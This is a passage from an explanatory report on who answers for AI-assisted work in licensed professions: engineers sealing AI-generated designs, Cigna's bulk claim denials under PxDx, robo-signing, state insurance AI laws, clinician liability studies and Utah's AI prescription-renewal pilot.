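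North Carolina has gone further. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2024) amended its general rule to require engineers to have "full professional knowledge" of work they seal, as well as control over it. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) apply that rule to AI. Engineers must verify the data they give the system, supervise work in progress as well as the final product, and keep records of inputs, outputs and checks. They must also be able to reproduce the output without any AI program.

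NCEES adopted a position statement on AI in 2025. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent it to engineers in the state in January 2026 and reproduced it in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026). In the statement, NCEES calls for independent checks of AI output before anyone uses it, but doesn't specify what makes a check independent. It also asks state boards to write more specific rules. The statement isn't part of Idaho's law or rules.

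Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) says that engineers remain responsible for the final decision. This is sensible but incomplete, because someone who just presses an approve button has also made a final decision. American boards also ask what the engineer did before that point.

### Can an engineer be in charge of a design that AI generated?

An engineer can probably seal a design drawn by AI if she sets the requirements, has the authority to change or reject the result, and checks it independently of the AI. She could do everything on Oregon's list of acts while an AI system produced the drawings.

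Suppose an AI system designs a floor for a library. It chooses a steel beam that spans 6 metres, rests on a support at each end and carries 20 kilonewtons (kN) per metre. The greatest bending moment, which measures how hard the load is trying to bend the beam, is

load × span² / 8 = 20 × 6² / 8 = 90 kN·m

If the steel may carry a stress of up to 165 newtons per square millimetre, the beam needs a *section modulus* (a measure of how well its shape resists bending) of about 545 cubic centimetres. The AI chose a beam with 600, so the beam passes.

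But suppose the AI assumed that the floor would hold desks, when the client plans to fill it with bookshelves and the true load is 30 kN per metre. The bending moment is then 135 kN·m and the beam needs a section modulus of about 818 cubic centimetres, so the one the AI chose is too weak. An engineer who copied the load from the AI's output would have done the arithmetic correctly and still approved a dangerous beam. To check the design independently, she has to start from what the client will put on the floor. Running the same software again wouldn't help, but a different program could if she worked out the loads and entered them herself. She would also have to check how far the beam sags and whether the connections at its ends can take the load.

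A calculation may not be enough to verify the strength of an unusual part. After the Hyatt collapse, Marshall and colleagues built copies of the walkway beams, loaded them in a laboratory and used the results to estimate the strength of the connections. If an AI system proposed a connection that no standard method covered, an engineer could order a similar test before construction.

North Carolina's requirement that an engineer be able to reproduce the output could cause problems if the board applied it literally. An AI system might compare 10,000 layouts and pick the one that uses the least steel. No engineer could repeat that search by hand, but she could check that the chosen layout is strong enough, and public safety depends on that. A more sensible reading would require her to reproduce the loads, forces and strengths in the chosen design, but not the search.

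An engineer doesn't need to check every part of a design equally hard. In the *Duncan* case, the court described how a fabricator's staff who aren't engineers can design simple connections by following a standard manual, although the structural engineer remains responsible. The walkway connections fell outside the manual because they carried concentrated loads, and if one failed the whole walkway would fall. An engineer could similarly let AI design routine connections and save her time for those where a single failure would be disastrous. She has to decide for herself which connections are routine, because a system that analyzes a connection incorrectly may also label it routine.

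Responsible charge would still limit how many designs she could seal, though the AI might be able to draft hundreds a week. Suppose a design takes her 40 hours by hand, and 10 hours if AI drafts it and she sets the requirements and checks the result. She can then seal four designs in a 40-hour week instead of one. If she sealed 40 a week, she would have an hour for each, and it would be hard to believe she had controlled them all.

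If AI designs checked by separate software eventually have fewer errors than engineers' designs, the extra hours this limit requires could raise the price of buildings without making them safer. The definitions of responsible charge make no exception for a system with a good record. Legislatures could add one for routine work, but they would need evidence about rare failures. A long run of buildings that haven't fallen down is weaker evidence than it seems, because a structure can stand for some time with almost no strength to spare, as each Hyatt walkway did for about a year.

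### Engineering that needs no seal

This applies only where the law requires a licence. The Missouri statute in the *Duncan* case exempted full-time employees of manufacturers when their engineering related to the company's own products. The court thought the exemption would cover engineers at a steel fabricator, which was one reason it refused to let Gillum shift his responsibility to Havens. If it had agreed with him, there could have been no licensed engineer responsible for the connections.

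Many states have a similar exemption, so much engineering, including the design of many cars and household appliances, goes ahead without a seal. Companies that sell AI design tools don't normally need a licensed engineer to seal the software either.

NSPE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that people who design, develop or oversee AI with a direct effect on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. NSPE's *AI Advances* describes a separate submission to a federal standards agency, in which the society proposed giving a licensed engineer or certified individual the authority to approve or reject an AI project. The authority to reject is the most useful part of the proposal, because a signature means little if the signer can't withhold it.

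It would be hard to apply responsible charge to the AI itself, though. Nobody can yet trace how a large neural network arrives at a particular drawing the way an engineer can follow a load through a beam to its supports. The licensed person at the software company could more realistically vouch for the tests the system had passed and the kinds of structure it was fit to design. The engineer using it would still have to check whether her library was one of those kinds.

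## Doctors who sign insurance denials in bulk

Engineers can lose their licences for sealing work they didn't direct. Doctors who work for American health insurers also sign decisions that the law reserves for their profession, but they seem to risk very little by signing without reviewing the case. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it as not medically necessary. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna signed such denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

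### How the software and the doctors divided the work

Cigna calls its system PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who joined the company in 2010, created it with his team. They listed certain tests and treatments, along with the diagnoses that justified each one. Software compared the procedure on a claim with the diagnosis. Cigna says it could pay the claim automatically if they matched. If they didn't, the software sent the claim to a *medical director*, a doctor employed to review claims, who signed the denial electronically. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds.

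In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", and it does seem closer to a lookup table than to a modern AI model. Any medical director could have understood it completely, so if the reporting is accurate, complexity doesn't explain why the doctors skipped their checks.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had persistent bone pain, and his own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A blood test in late 2021 confirmed it. In a letter signed by a medical director, Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. Someone who only matched two codes would not learn that his symptoms and his doctor's suspicion were the reason for the test.

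Before PxDx, Cigna often paid small claims like this one because a normal review, by a nurse and then a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars. PxDx made these claims cheap to deny. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Cigna acknowledged in an internal presentation that patients might pay more themselves, but it added the test.

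### What a doctor could read in 1.2 seconds

According to internal documents described by ProPublica, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, a person can read about five words in 1.2 seconds.

The counts alone rule out careful review, even if the average is wrong. The medical director who signed van Terheyden's letter denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she had worked 40 eight-hour days and done nothing else, she would have had 9.5 seconds for each. Cigna would have needed almost 19 full-time doctors to spend three minutes on each of her claims. Two colleagues denied more than 80,000 and 63,000 claims in the same period, leaving them at most 14 and 18 seconds per claim on the same schedule.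 None of the three responded to the reporters.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody lost care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that both sides submitted, Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. It says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. The filing gives no alternative figure. A doctor could hardly read a coverage policy in six seconds, though she might be able to compare two codes.

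She could, however, check a rule once and apply it to a batch. If 50 claims listed the same test and diagnosis, she could read the policy, confirm that it didn't cover that combination, and sign all 50. This would be a real check of Cigna's list, but she would learn nothing about the 50 patients from it.

### No penalty for the person who signed

ProPublica reports no fine or licensing action against any of the doctors, and there appears to have been none since. The company sent each medical director a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. Doctors who slowed down to read files would have looked less productive, and they had little to fear from signing quickly.

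A medical board could act in principle. In *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997), an Arizona appeals court held that an insurer's medical director had made a medical decision when he refused to approve gallbladder surgery, so the state's board could review his conduct. But boards depend heavily on complaints, and a patient who receives a denial letter can't see how long the doctor spent on the decision.

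Patients have sued the company instead. In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, filed in California in July 2023, they claim that Cigna's benefit plans promised decisions by a medical director but software made them. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case proceed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Cigna had argued that its doctors did decide, since they approved or denied each claim. The judge held that the plan's wording couldn't be read to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that, on the patients' allegations, a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm.

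The judge had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true, so he has not found that Cigna did any of this. He also dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits. The surviving claims resemble a charge of plan stamping against an engineer, because they concern who made the decision rather than whether it was right. If the patients win, the company will have to change its process or pay money, but no doctor will lose a licence.

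Three of the six original plaintiffs couldn't pursue these claims. Cigna produced a statement from one of its medical officers that the company sends a particular kind of letter after every PxDx denial, and that these plaintiffs had received none. The three suspected that Cigna was hiding its use of PxDx but had no evidence. Another plaintiff dropped out in August 2026, leaving two, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

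Later that month both sides proposed a new timetable in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The patients would ask the court by 29 October to let them represent everyone in the same position, and both sides would finish arguing over that request in March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. Cigna has handed over almost 2.1 million pages of documents, and its witnesses are also testifying for a similar case in Connecticut, so reliable figures on how the doctors worked may still emerge.

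### Mortgage employees who swore false oaths

A serious personal penalty would not necessarily have made the doctors check. Before 2010, some employees of American mortgage companies faced such a penalty and still didn't check.

In many states a lender has to go to court to take a borrower's home. An employee swears in an affidavit to how much the borrower owes, based on personal knowledge or a review of the lender's records. Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed as many as 10,000 affidavits and other documents a month. In a 160-hour month, that left him less than a minute for each. He admitted that he hadn't checked many of the facts he swore to and had signed without a notary present. Employees of other lenders gave similar testimony, and newspapers called them "robo-signers". Several large lenders suspended foreclosures in the autumn of 2010.

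A person who knowingly lies under oath can go to prison, but prosecutors charged very few people. The best-known person convicted was Lorraine Brown, president of DocX, a company that prepared mortgage documents for lenders. Her staff had forged signatures on more than a million documents, and a federal judge sentenced her to five years in prison in 2013. Nevada charged two managers from DocX's parent company, but a judge dismissed the case. Stephan does not appear to have faced charges. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other abuses. Much of that sum came as easier terms for borrowers, not cash.

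The threat of prosecution failed partly because hardly anyone questioned the affidavits. Most of the borrowers had fallen behind on their payments and didn't contest the case, so no lawyer asked the signer what he had read. The amounts were often roughly right, but the signer had falsely sworn that he had checked them. To convict him, a prosecutor would have had to prove that the signer knew his oath was false, even though his employer treated the procedure as routine. But if he refused to sign, he could have lost his job immediately.

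Outsiders discovered both practices by learning how much one person had signed. A defence lawyer got the number from Stephan under oath, and the reporters got Cigna's numbers from a spreadsheet. A regulator could ask every insurer for the same figures each month and spot a signer who had nine seconds for each case, without deciding whether any single denial was wrong.

### A licensed professional, but for how long?

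California already allowed only licensed doctors or other competent health professionals to deny care as medically unnecessary, and the patients suing Cigna rely on that rule. The legislature went further in 2024 with SB 1120, which took effect on 1 January 2025, as Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers* explains.

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) bars any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. That wording is broad enough to cover PxDx, whatever Cigna calls it. A licensed professional must make the decision by reviewing and considering the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history "as applicable", and the patient's individual circumstances.

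So the California law requires more than a licensed doctor's signature. A medical director who looks only at two codes has probably not considered the patient's history. An insurer could argue that the history isn't "applicable" to a simple blood test, and that the codes were the only circumstances the treating doctor presented. The law sets no minimum time for a review, and the reviewer can be an employee of the insurer.

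The section also requires the insurer to give the treating doctor the name and direct phone number of the professional responsible for each denial. This may slow down bulk signing. If a medical director signed 121,000 denials in two months and treating doctors called her about only 1% of them, she would have to take about 30 calls every working day and explain decisions she might know nothing about.

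The state can impose a financial penalty on the health plan for each failure to comply, but not on the doctor who signed the denial. This gives the company a reason to hire more reviewers, but gives a reviewer no reason to refuse an impossible quota beyond those she already had, such as the risk to her licence.

California's SB 1120 doesn't stop software from approving claims, so an insurer that wants to save on doctors' time can let the software approve them. This protects patients better than an arrangement like that of US certifying officers, for whom refusing a payment is the safer choice.

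Doctors' and insurers' interests shaped the debate over the bill. The California Medical Association, whose members get paid when insurers approve their claims, sponsored it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024), three insurers' associations opposed the bill unless the legislature removed the requirement for a licensed professional to give final approval. The state senate had already passed it 37 to 0.

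Other states have since passed their own versions:

- Texas has barred companies that review claims from using automated systems to make a denial, even in part, since September 2025.
- Maryland's law, in force since October 2025, resembles California's.
- Nebraska has only prohibited AI from being the sole basis for a denial since January 2026, so a quick human signature might be enough.
- Arizona has required a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually since the middle of 2026. The director must use independent medical judgment and can't rely solely on a recommendation from another source.

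Arizona's wording comes closest to prohibiting what the reporters described, but "independent" refers to the doctor's thinking, not to who pays her. None of the four laws sets a minimum time. State laws like these also don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans who get insurance through work, because federal law exempts those plans from state insurance regulation.

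Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose in place of traditional Medicare, require a doctor or other suitable professional to review a denial on medical grounds. An algorithm can't override the patient's individual circumstances. In January 2026, Medicare began a trial called WISeR in six states, in which technology companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments. A licensed clinician has to make each denial, but the clinician works for the technology company, which receives a share of the money Medicare saves.

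### How often the denials were wrong

Nobody has published figures on whether SB 1120 changed the number of denials in California. The older national figures mostly describe appeals. KFF, a health research organisation, found that Medicare Advantage plans denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of those denials, and the plans fully or partly reversed more than 80% of the denials that were appealed. ProPublica reported that a congressional committee chair cited a similar figure, about 80%, for a group of Cigna's denials when she questioned the company about PxDx.

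This doesn't mean that 80% of all denials were wrong, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and an appeal may supply documents that the first request lacked. But if only 20% of the denials that nobody appealed were wrong, that would still be more than 560,000 wrong decisions in a year that no one corrected.

People appeal denials of ordinary claims even less often. The senator who wrote SB 1120 cited data showing that insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed fewer than 0.2% of them, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance*. Cigna expected appeals against 5% of PxDx denials. If its list were wrong in one case in ten, 30,000 of the 300,000 denials would be errors, and a 5% appeal rate would correct at most 1,500 of them.

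According to the insurance broker NFP, a US Senate committee linked claims software to a surge in denials of care after hospital stays. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for such care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, but the software may not explain the whole increase, because the company could have tightened its policies at the same time. Since March 2026, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage and some other plans to publish their denial and appeal rates, which may provide better data. The rule covers only requests for approval before treatment, so the published rates would leave out denials like van Terheyden's, which came afterward.

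### Whether simple claims need a reader

Muney told the reporters that making doctors review each denial by hand would be inefficient and would require many more doctors. He also argued that everyone benefits when insurers avoid paying for unnecessary care. He has a point about claims that depend only on a code. If the policy excludes a test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor who reads the same two codes 50 times will get the same answer 50 times. The judge in the Cigna case also acknowledged a drawback, writing that California's rule prevents people from buying a cheaper policy that lets someone other than a health professional decide.

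The extra cost might be modest. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, three minutes of her time costs $7.50, compared with $350 for van Terheyden's blood test. But that assumes she already has the patient's records. The insurer would often have to request them from the treating doctor, whose office would have to find and send them.

A claim that needs no medical judgment doesn't need a doctor's signature. The signature implies that a doctor considered the case, which may discourage the patient from appealing. It would be more honest to let software reject a claim with a missing or mismatched code, tell the patient that software did so, and invite the treating doctor to correct it. ProPublica notes that Medicare already blocks wrongly coded claims automatically but doesn't automatically reject claims on medical grounds.

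That would not have helped van Terheyden, whose claim depended on his symptoms. A slower review at Cigna might not have helped him either. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, even though the test was meant to find out whether he had one. He then took the case to an outside reviewer, who found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

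State regulators could get some of the benefit of outside review without sending every claim to an outside doctor. They could have independent doctors check a random sample of 300 of an insurer's denials against the patients' records each month. If the doctors found 30 unjustified, the regulator could order the insurer to reopen every denial made under the same faulty rules, including those that patients never appealed.

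## Clinicians who answer for diagnostic and prescribing AI

An insurer's medical director seems to risk little by signing too fast. A doctor who treats patients risks more, because an injured patient can sue her for malpractice and the state can take away her licence.

### Why a doctor can lose either way

To win a malpractice case in the US, a patient must show that the doctor owed him a duty, fell below the standard of care and injured him as a result. The standard of care is what a reasonably competent doctor in the same specialty would have done. A court therefore asks whether a competent doctor would have followed the AI's advice for this patient, not simply whether the advice was right.

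Suppose a radiologist sees nothing wrong on a brain scan, but the AI flags a bleed. If she dismisses the flag and the bleed is real, the patient's lawyer will ask why she ignored a warning. If she accepts it and unnecessary treatment harms the patient, the lawyer will ask why she gave up her own judgement. Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, calls this a "bind" in a paper that Mondaq describes.

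The risks of accepting and rejecting AI advice aren't equal, though. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a case in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice and the patient was harmed. Participants were more lenient towards a doctor who accepted advice to give the standard treatment than towards one who rejected it. They showed no similar leniency towards a doctor who rejected advice to depart from standard treatment. So a doctor is safest when she follows AI advice to give the standard treatment.

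Courts have decided few cases about medical AI. *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) notes that worry over who will pay for an injury may put people off using such AI. Doctors rarely pay damages themselves, because in the US their insurers usually pay and in England the National Health Service pays for its staff. But an American doctor's career can still suffer, because a payment on her behalf is recorded in a federal database that hospitals check before they let her practise.

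### Mock jurors and the missed bleed

*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025) tested how an AI's opinion affects blame. The researchers asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The participants were laypeople (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions of the case. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

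| Version of the case | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, but half its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had flagged the problem the radiologist missed, the share of jurors siding with the patient was 17 percentage points higher than with no AI for the bleed, and 14 points higher for the cancer. When the AI had missed it too, the share was only 6 points lower for the bleed and 2 for the cancer, differences that could easily be chance. So unless jurors learn the error rates, an AI that disagrees with the radiologist hurts her defence more than one that agrees helps it. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors who were given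 error rates judged radiologists less harshly when the AI had contradicted them, though the table shows a much larger effect for the bleed than for the cancer.

A radiologist who knew these results would have a reason to accept nearly every alarm. If half the alarms were false, about half the flagged patients would get a follow-up they didn't need. Few of them would sue over a second scan, whereas a patient whose bleed she dismissed might well. Her liability would therefore encourage her to delegate the decision to the AI.

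The same team then tested whether a radiologist's way of working with AI affects how people judge her mistakes. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When she had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when she had also read it beforehand. Bernstein told AJMC (2026), a journal of managed care, that reading twice takes longer but should reduce liability. If the second reading took two minutes, it would add two hours to a day of 60 scans.

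These experiments measure how individuals react to a short written case. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other, and most claims never reach a jury. But the second result is encouraging, because the radiologist gets credit for forming her own opinion before the AI could influence it. The result doesn't show whether she would catch more bleeds that way.

### How clinicians behave when the AI is wrong

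Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed how strong that influence can be. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

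The experiment's AI was wrong in 30% of cases, which would make it a poor product, so the results show the damage from each error and not the overall effect of using AI. If the most experienced group would have got 75% right without help (an invented figure), they would do better with the AI as long as it was wrong in fewer than about 20% of cases.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent trial, of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, so their training evidently didn't make them immune to the errors. The trial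 was small, and the doctors couldn't harm a real patient or be sued, so it can't show how they would behave when personally liable. Experiments that vary accountability are better evidence on that.

Trials in ordinary practice have had more favourable results. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, an AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the low-risk images and two read the riskiest. *Interval Cancer, Sensitivity, and Specificity Comparing AI-Supported Mammography Screening with Standard Double Reading* (Gommers et al., 2026) compares this with two radiologists reading every image. Between screenings, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group were diagnosed with cancer, against 1.76 in the other group, so AI support was at least no worse. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, with no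 increase in false alarms. Some radiologists may still have made mistakes by following the AI, but the programme's overall results were no worse.

Even if AI improves results now, doctors may become worse at checking it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the same months may have contributed to the decline. If using AI does reduce doctors' skill, a court could hold them to a standard that their own hospital's equipment is making harder to meet.

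### Answers a doctor can't check

A radiologist can check an AI's reading of a scan by looking at the scan again, and a doctor can check a prescription it suggests by recalculating the dose or looking for a drug allergy in the notes. Clinicians can't check some other AI outputs this way. If a system estimates that a patient has a high chance of developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, a doctor can examine the patient but can't tell whether the estimate is right.

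Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, compared one such system's alerts with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays. The system missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. A doctor at a single bedside could not have discovered this, because it takes the records of thousands of patients, which normally only the hospital or the vendor would have.

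Other answers fall in between. An AI may detect a weak heart from an electrical trace that looks normal to a cardiologist. An ultrasound scan can then show whether the AI is right, but only if someone orders the scan and pays for it.

Lawton, Morgan and Porter (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, argue that the usual design, in which AI recommends and a clinician decides, reduces the clinician to a "sense check". She takes on liability for a product she didn't design and whose reasoning she can't follow. She is also easier to sue than the developer, because the patient can compare her conduct with that of other doctors, whereas proving a defect in the software may require access to the developer's records. Lawton and colleagues also worry that clinicians may be distressed if they blame themselves for the harm, and may have less time to discuss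 treatment with patients.

The usual reply is that society licenses doctors to exercise clinical judgement. Doctors already rely on laboratory tests and drugs they didn't design, and the law expects them to notice when a result doesn't fit the patient. One interviewee in The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, says clinicians are still liable for a bad decision "even if AI is driving that".

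The reply is convincing when the doctor can see the evidence for herself. If an AI recommends penicillin and the notes record an allergy, she should catch it, and she doesn't need to understand neural networks to do so. The reply is much weaker for the sepsis score. A doctor who trusts a blood result is relying on the laboratory, which has to test its equipment against known samples. If nobody has tested the AI in an equivalent way, her licence doesn't show that its scores are accurate. The hospital that bought the system should answer for its error rate, and the doctor for how she treated the patient given that rate.

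Medical Economics (2025) describes a brief by researchers at Johns Hopkins and the University of Texas at Austin, who fear that assistive AI will increase doctors' liability and strain unless hospitals and lawmakers support them. Doctors' defence organisations share the concern, though they have a financial interest in moving liability away from doctors.

### Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

In most of medicine, a named doctor stays responsible for what an AI recommends. Utah has tried removing much of that responsibility. A 2024 law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend particular rules so that a company can test a product. In January 2026, Utah announced that Doctronic, a health technology company, would use AI to renew prescriptions.

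The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's AI to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It covers a list of about 190 medicines, including statins, blood-pressure drugs, inhalers, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The AI can't start a new prescription, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025 for 12 months, with the option of one extension. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state later dropped two drugs from the list.

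A patient proves her identity, uploads a photo of the pill bottle and pays $4. The system compares the photo with a national prescription database. She then answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. If the system approves the renewal, it sends the prescription to a pharmacy. It refers cases that look complicated to a doctor.

Doctors review fewer cases as the pilot progresses:

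- For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards.
- After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes the first stage as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, not 250 patients overall. The list has at least nine categories, so if those are the classes, doctors would review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance.

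### Who answers for a bad renewal

Utah can normally discipline a company for practising medicine without a licence, and a doctor for putting her name to a prescription she hasn't considered. Its licensing division agreed to do neither for renewals within the pilot. A doctor who works for Doctronic therefore can't lose her licence over a renewal issued in her name that she never saw, as long as she relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and doesn't deal directly with the patient or another health professional.

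This gives her an incentive not to check, because a careful doctor could face more risk of discipline than one who never looks. If she phones a patient because something looks wrong, she has dealt with him directly, and the protection may no longer apply. If she reviews a renewal, she has also arguably done more than lend her name.

The waiver covers discipline but not lawsuits, so a patient who is harmed keeps every legal remedy. Doctronic has promised to cover any claims against the state offices involved. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the company's malpractice insurance holds the AI to the same standard as a doctor. This insurance should help injured patients get paid, and an insurer that expects many claims can raise its price or refuse cover. But TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the Stanford health law scholar Michelle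 Mello considers the contract unclear on Doctronic's accountability for prescribing errors.

The pharmacist who dispenses the drug is also a licensed professional, and the waiver doesn't extend to pharmacists outside the company. The agreement requires Doctronic to tell pharmacists when an AI has issued a renewal, and pharmacists can refer the renewal to a doctor. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a law firm's analysis, raises the question of how a pharmacist's own responsibility applies when an AI made the decision. If nobody settles this, the pharmacist could end up as the liability sink, with less information than the doctor would have had.

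### Results so far

In the first five months, according to the state's figures reported by TechTarget, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious. Out of 1,000 requests, that would be about 65 renewals that a doctor wouldn't yet have approved and 87 overcautious referrals.

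The doctors judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so their agreement isn't an independent check. Metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, can be dangerous for someone with badly failing kidneys. A recent blood test would reveal the problem, but if the patient doesn't know about it or forgets to mention it, the AI and the doctor would make the same mistake. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring access to patients' health records and compared the advantages with how doctors routinely renew prescriptions. That comparison is fair, since human doctors also renew prescriptions on incomplete information, but it addresses only whether the AI is worse than current practice and leaves open whether anyone can catch its errors.

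Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), which draws on reporting by the radio station KUER, gives later figures. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Doctronic claims 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Even if the AI completed 600 renewals without harming anyone, the true rate of harm could be as high as about one in 200. The company also reports only the harm it knows about.

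After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits, according to its web page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential weaknesses.

### Whether liability held anything back

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused a day later. The Utah Department of Commerce argued in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was safe because a doctor was still approving every renewal, and noted that the board's role is advisory. Perrone (2026) reported in July in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that doctors were still reviewing all renewals, but that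 the company expected to move to full automation soon.

Only licensed professionals may prescribe in Utah, so the AI couldn't have renewed a prescription by itself without the waiver, even if every doctor had accepted the risk. The state also protected the named prescribers separately, which suggests that somebody expected doctors to refuse without protection, though it may just have been careful drafting. Liability and licensing mostly determined who needed an exemption, and the state could grant one by contract.

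The need for an exemption slowed Doctronic down in a useful way, because it let the state limit the drugs, require doctors to review the early renewals and demand monthly reports. A hospital that buys AI to advise its own doctors often doesn't need such permission, and liability hasn't kept doctors away from those tools. In an American Medical Association survey, 66% of doctors said they used some form of AI in 2024, up from 38% a year earlier, though much of that use was for paperwork.

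A bill in Congress would make the exemption permanent. Representative David Schweikert introduced the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 in January 2025. It would let an AI qualify as a prescribing practitioner if the state authorises it and the Food and Drug Administration has approved or cleared it. The bill doesn't settle who would pay for a prescribing error. The House referred it to a committee, and it appears to have gone no further. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

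In October 2026, Utah announced three more pilots, described in Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state is testing whether the technology can widen access to care without replacing doctors' judgement. In one pilot, August AI will also renew prescriptions. In another, Nolla Health lets an AI write first prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. Nolla met the licensing board before the launch, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

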